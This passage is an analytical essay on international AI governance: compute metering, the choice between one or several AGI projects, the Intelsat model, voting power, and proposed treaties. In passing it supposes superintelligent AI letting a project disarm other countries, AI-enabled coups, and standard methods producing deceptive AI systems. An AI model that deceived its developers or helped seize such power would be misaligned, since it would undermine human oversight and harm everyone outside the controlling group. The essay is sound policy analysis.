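On November 9, six countries (including France and Canada) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outsiders test models "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta were using about 42% of the five leading American developers' compute at the end of 2025, so even a strict version would have left out a large part of the frontier.

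Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres can call a meeting, but he can't make the United States or China accept inspectors. The excluded countries are the most likely to welcome a framework because they have no frontier projects to slow down.

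China has little reason to like the American proposals. Amodei wants to coordinate with Beijing on safety while tightening the controls on chips, chipmaking machines and remote access to data centres. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called his September plan an attempt to curb China's AI and keep an American monopoly. Beijing would be cooperating with rivals who were still trying to reduce its market share. Amodei answers that American companies can slow down only because they have a lead, which the controls protect. Both positions make sense, and together they make an agreement less likely.

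The two governments have made progress on a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House took steps to set it up around a state visit in September, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it won't reveal cheating, because a government that is secretly training a forbidden model is unlikely to report it.

### Checking what the chips are doing

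States that don't trust each other need a way to detect violations of a treaty, even if they rely on the threat of sabotage (MAIM) to punish violators. Compute is the most promising thing to check, because large training runs are hard to hide and inspectors can count operations more easily than they can track ideas. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as meters inside the chips, are the least mature.

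| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Misses privately run data centres | Usable now |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether chips are training AI, with 95% accuracy in tests | Nobody has tested it properly against users who disguise their work | Usable now with cooperative owners |
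| Power monitoring | Where large clusters are running | Can't tell AI training from a climate simulation | Usable now for rough detection |
| Identity checks on customers | Who is renting the chips | Customers can split their work among providers | Near term |
| Meters inside chips | How many operations each chip has performed | No working prototype | Needs research |

Engineers have proposed several kinds of meter. One design scatters about 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each of which stops the chip when its allowance runs out. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. A second design puts a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The cheapest option would adapt the performance counters that H100s already have, but their makers designed them to find faults, not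 to resist a hostile owner.

Chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop a proper meter, and about four more years to get it into enough data centres, so a treaty that depended on such meters could hardly begin before 2032. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold before metered ones became available would make up only about 3% of the total four years later. These older chips would matter less by then, but they could still train any model they could train before.

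Ansari argues that a meter can work even if a state could defeat it. Nuclear inspectors use seals that a state can break but can't easily repair unnoticed, and AI inspectors could rely on the same principle. Regular visits would then limit how long a state could cheat before the others found out.

Even a perfect compute meter would miss violations that need little compute, such as distillation or further training of an existing model. It also can't show whether a new model is helping to design its successor, which is what Amodei's waiting period would restrict. To check that, an inspector has to look at the company's internal records. Governments may find such inspections intolerable, because an inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help a rival. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) gives this as a main reason states seldom agree to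 limit weapons.

Excluded states also object that metering would increase the power of the countries that design and make the chips. A chip that needs its licence renewed periodically will stop if nobody renews it, so whoever issues the licences could shut down a data centre in Brazil or France. This would be much like Washington's June order shutting off Fable 5, except that the owner could not switch to an open-weight model, because the chips would not run. Most of the relevant designers are American and governed by American law.

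This worry already affects sales. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors. Nvidia denied that they did and said publicly that chips should not have kill switches. A treaty that required a licence check in every chip would give Beijing a much better reason to buy from Huawei. Those chips would then need meters that American inspectors trusted.

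A meter that only recorded operations could reduce the danger, since it would reveal cheating without letting anyone turn off a foreign data centre. If a treaty required an off switch, several governments could each hold part of the key, so that none could use it alone. Engineers in every member state could inspect the meter if its design were public, and open designs already exist for the security processor it would need. To make such an offer, the United States would have to give up some of its current control over chips, and its November rule on foreign data centres moved in the opposite direction.

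## One project, several projects or an international one

Under an agreement to slow down, each company or country keeps its own AI project, and so keeps the means to cheat. Some researchers would go further and move the most advanced work into a joint project, a single organisation in which several companies or states develop frontier AI together. Its members would have less reason to race one another, but everyone else would face a supplier or rival more powerful than any company is today.

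### One American project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine the simplest version of this choice in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024). They define centralising as merging the Western developers of AGI or shutting down all but the leader. They treat "Western" as more or less American, and expect that either step would need the US government's involvement.

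A merger would end the race between American companies. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit is smaller than it seems, because regulation could restrain separate companies too, and because companies sometimes compete to look responsible. Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators, which followed Amodei's, is a mild example of such competition.

The effect of a merger on the race with China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead can stop for a few months at a dangerous point without falling behind. Pooling American chips should lengthen the lead, but the gain might be modest. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 the five leading American developers together had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. If OpenAI kept growing at the same rate, it would have that much on its own about eleven months later.

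China could respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find pausing politically impossible. O'Rourke (2024), in a comment on the essay, doubts that the merged project would be faster, because it would probably be managed worse than the best of several competing companies. Hadshar tentatively agreed.

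It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure than several. A single project would have fewer networks to defend and could count on the government's best protection, but it would attract more serious attacks, and sooner. If it grew very large, it would also have more staff for spies to recruit.

Hadshar and Davidson object to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. When there are several companies, engineers at one have the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct at another, and each company has to sell its better systems or lose customers to its rivals, even if no rule requires it to. A single project could keep its best AI for itself and would work far more closely with the White House. Both changes would make an AI-enabled coup easier. The government could require the project to license its models to other companies, but a sufficiently powerful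 project might ignore the requirement.

They conclude, very tentatively, that centralising would probably do more harm than good. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, at under 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone who put the chance at 50% could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer one project, if one project would be more careful.

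They also don't think centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but a second developer can survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, because half the revenue would cover its costs. To stop the leader from getting too far ahead, they suggest making it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

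### Fewer targets and fewer attempts

Critics reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Suppose foreign spies have a 30% chance of stealing the models of one heavily guarded project. If thefts were independent, three projects would match that overall risk only if each kept its own risk to about 11%. That would be difficult, although spies who stole from the weakest company might get only an older model. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could provide or require strong security at several companies, but admit they would have to reconsider if it couldn't.

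A reader commenting on the essay online makes a related point about accidents, comparing developing AGI to drawing balls from an urn in which some balls are disastrous. More projects mean more draws. If each of five projects had an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%.

The risks from different projects wouldn't really be independent, because developers use similar methods and hire from one another. A single project could also train a dozen dangerous systems, so the number of projects is a poor measure of how many chances there are for something to go wrong. The critics want somebody with the authority to stop everyone from training another system until the last one has been inspected. A regulator that had to approve each large training run could do this without merging any projects.

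One of the essay's authors answered that a single careful company could also save the others. If it found a reliable way to build safe AI, or produced strong evidence that standard methods lead to deceptive systems, its competitors would have no excuse for carrying on as before. The reader doubted that a company would share such valuable secrets. In a later exchange the same author, by then more worried about racing, wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six. The United States has about five, so on this view some consolidation would help.

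### The satellite consortium

A project owned by several countries would be harder for any one government to misuse. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) finds a precedent in the consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to create the system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Members contributed capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

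Votes depended on expected use, estimated from long-distance telephone traffic, which gave the United States about 60%. Its share would shrink as other countries joined, but could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support too. But on budgets, contracts and launches, 8.5% was enough if the members still disagreed after 60 days, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

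The Europeans had considered building a rival system but lacked the technology, so they accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate. They got much better terms in the permanent agreements of 1973, which capped the American vote at 40%, ended COMSAT's management after a transition, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Everyone had expected the American lead to shrink, and the United States had in effect given up later influence to get a quick start on its own terms.

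Intelsat's members stayed together for as long as they needed it. It had a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade, and the Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, stayed small. Then regional satellites and fibre-optic cables gave members alternatives, and the United States lost its political reason for subsidising Intelsat when the Cold War ended. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

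AI may lack the condition that made this bargain work, because a country with the best AI might use it to extend its lead. It would then have less reason to give up votes five years after signing than on the day it signed. This is Fearon's commitment problem inside an alliance. But America's allies have more to bargain with than Europe had in 1964, because the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to get AI chips.

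AI also has more important military uses than communications satellites do, and armed forces built their own classified satellite systems. A commenter on the Intelsat proposal thinks a multinational project could hardly stop its technology from spreading. The case of the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs is a good reason to take that concern seriously.

### Votes and power

Intelsat's members other than the United States began with about 40% of the votes between them and could not outvote it on an ordinary decision even if they all voted together. A member's share of the votes is often a poor guide to its influence. Suppose four countries have 40, 25, 20 and 15% of the votes in a joint project.

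| Votes needed | Smallest groups that can decide | Smallest groups that can block |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | The 40% member and any one other, or the three others together | The same groups |
| Two-thirds | The 40% member and any two others | The 40% member alone, or any two of the others |

Under a simple majority, no member can decide or block anything alone. The members with 25, 20 and 15% are in the same position, because each can form a majority with the largest member, but no two of them can form one without it. Under the two-thirds rule, the largest member can veto any decision but needs two partners to pass one, because even with the 25% member it has only 65% of the vote.

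In 1965, the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a way to measure voting power. It counts how often each member's departure would turn a winning group into a losing one, and gives each member its share of the total. With a simple majority, the largest member is decisive six times and the other three twice each, so it has 50% of the power and they have about 17% each. With a two-thirds majority, the largest is decisive four times and the others still twice each, so it has 40% and they have 20% each.

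A small change in members' shares can greatly change their voting power. If the 20% member sold 2 points to the 25% member, the two largest would have 67% and could pass anything under the two-thirds rule. The buyer's power would rise from 20% to 30%. The seller's would fall to 10%, as would the smallest member's, even though it had sold nothing. In the European Economic Community of 1958, a decision by qualified majority needed 12 of 17 votes. Luxembourg had one vote, which could never change the outcome because every other member had an even number.

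Banzhaf's count treats all combinations as equally likely, although allies tend to vote together. It also leaves out any power that doesn't come from votes. The Netherlands might have 2% of the votes in a joint project, but the project would need ASML's machines. A government can also send soldiers into the data centres on its soil.

### An American-led partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies in which the allies would probably have no votes. Washington would consult them and then decide. Allies could negotiate terms before joining, and could later object or withdraw. Belfield compares the arrangement to the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft that several countries helped pay for and the United States controls.

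The partnership would begin with a pilot, in which it would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model. Users in member countries could reach the model online, or licensed companies could run copies of it. If the pilot went well, the members would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster.

Companies would eventually join because chip designers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps later only to the partnership. When it moved on to the next generation, licensed companies could buy the old chips. A developer outside the partnership couldn't get the hardware to train a private frontier model, even though no law would prohibit one. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, each year's sales make up about 60% of all the AI computing power sold up to that point, so a buyer that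 took everything for a year would have more compute than everyone else combined.

The partnership would replace the race between American companies with bargaining over licences and profits. Belfield hopes other countries would find it less threatening than a purely American project, since a president could hardly prepare a surprise attack without several allies and companies finding out. That offers some reassurance, but allies who are only consulted can't stop an attack. The plan also excludes China for fear of espionage and denies it the newest chips, which would extend the present dispute over export controls.

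Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement. Its low feasibility ranking is probably the easiest to defend, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to wait for chips they can now buy freely.

### Could the first project rule the world?

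In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Hadshar give a reason for putting firmer limits on Washington. Whoever governs the first AGI project decides what its systems are trained to obey. If those systems soon produced superintelligence, the project could automate most of the economy, build an army of machines and disarm other countries. For a time it would decide what happened to everybody, making it a world government in practice even if its founders had not intended that.

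The argument holds only if AI progress is very fast, continues for a long time and needs little help from outside the project. MacAskill and Hadshar say only that we can't rule this out. Other states might also threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until the project shared its models. If nuclear deterrents survived, as Fearon expects, the project would be extremely powerful but would still have to deal with Russia and China.

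MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies to a company or a single government, because the other members could resist if one turned authoritarian. They would make the first arrangement explicitly temporary. They would also fix each country's voting share in advance, because if every citizen had one vote, a country could take over by creating millions of digital citizens.

MacAskill turns these ideas into a plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply the chip industry. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member. The project would hire one or more existing companies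 to develop the AI, and members would stop training frontier models outside it.

The United States would get 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what rules the AI follows and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty at the end omits this condition.

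That omission could remove the main check on the United States, which would hold 52% of the shares. The other eight founders would hold 15%, and 10% would go to countries that cooperate. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages, partly to companies, which get no vote. If only countries' shares count, the United States would begin with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to make even major decisions alone. Under the founders' condition, it would always need the support of at least five of the other eight founders.

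MacAskill adds physical safeguards against a US takeover of the project. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, in the other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches in every data centre. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six agreed. If each leader could use the switches alone, New Zealand could shut down a data centre in Texas despite its tiny share of the vote. It might not dare to, but the US government would have to consider the possibility.

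*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that one or more companies develop AGI, rather than a government project. People worldwide could buy shares, and governments would strengthen the protection against expropriation. This could start sooner than a treaty, but it would spread profits much more than control. Google and Amazon own part of Anthropic but have no votes there, and no foreign shareholder could have stopped the American order against Fable 5 in June. If there were several companies, they would also still be racing unless governments separately agreed on limits.

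### A treaty run by two states

All of these projects would try to build AGI. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty to stop everyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using existing models but could retrain them only slightly. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to move to a monitored site. The treaty would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer.

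An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first and perhaps only members. It would act by consensus, so each member would have a veto. The council would appoint the head of the technical body that runs the inspections, and either member could overrule that body's decisions. The council could also amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them.

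This would directly end the race between the two states, since neither could train a stronger model, or relax the ban without the other's consent. It would also put everyone else under their joint authority. A French company planning a training run of 10²³ operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present in the data centre. France would have no vote on whether the council later lowered the limit.

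Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty works only if both powers are satisfied with it, and that a small council can respond more quickly. The council could admit other states. They add that on the present course a handful of people could control superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more than the treaty would. This is a serious answer if superintelligence is close, but for a government that doubts that it is, the treaty mainly preserves the lead of the two countries that already have most of the chips.

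The draft is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in that the United States and China would have to obey the same training limits as everyone else. But it would be much harder to enforce against them, because surprise inspections and findings that a member has broken the treaty both need the council's consensus, so either country could veto both in its own case. The remaining checks are routine monitoring, spying and force. As a last resort, the draft allows any member to sabotage or bomb a project that credible evidence shows to be aimed at superintelligence, and it includes a request that other members not treat this as aggression. Between the United States and China, this amounts to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) with agreed rules.

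### Leaving and being left out

| Design | Who joins | Who decides | Who gets access | Who can leave | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single American project | US developers, by merger or closure | Project leaders and the US government | Whoever the project chooses | Individual staff | US government |
| Allied partnership | The US, allies and companies | The US, after consulting | Users in member states | Any ally or company | Chip sellers, by choosing their customers |
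| MacAskill's project | Nine founders, then others | The US alone, or two-thirds on major matters | Members; cooperating outsiders get less | The draft doesn't say | Members, by cutting off AI trade |
| Superintelligence treaty | The US and China, then as many states as possible | The US and China, by consensus | Members, to existing AI | Any state, after 12 months | Any member, by force if necessary |

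The right to leave protects a member only if its departure would hurt the others. If Canada left Belfield's partnership, the cluster it had helped pay for would stay in the United States. If the Netherlands left and could stop ASML's exports, the partnership would have trouble expanding. Washington would presumably give the Dutch more say than the Canadians, though neither would have a vote.

Leaving the superintelligence treaty would be much harder. A departing state would have to destroy or hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and other members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence. The right to leave would therefore be of little use to Brazil. The United States or China could probably keep its chips if it left, because only the other country could force it to give them up, and trying to do so might start a war.

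MacAskill's plan would give outsiders the most. A country that didn't attack members, and didn't train models using more than 10²⁷ operations without permission, would get access to some of the project's AI, a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the profits. The plan sets aside 10% of the project for such countries, with half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get a little under 1% of the project, while the United States would get 52%.

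India can now choose among several American companies and Chinese open-weight models. It might well refuse to give up that choice for 1% of a project in which one country could outvote all the others. If its government expected superintelligence within a few years, it might accept, because the alternative could be no share at all. But India would have neither a vote nor a kill switch, so it would have to trust the project to keep giving it its share once the project no longer needed its cooperation.
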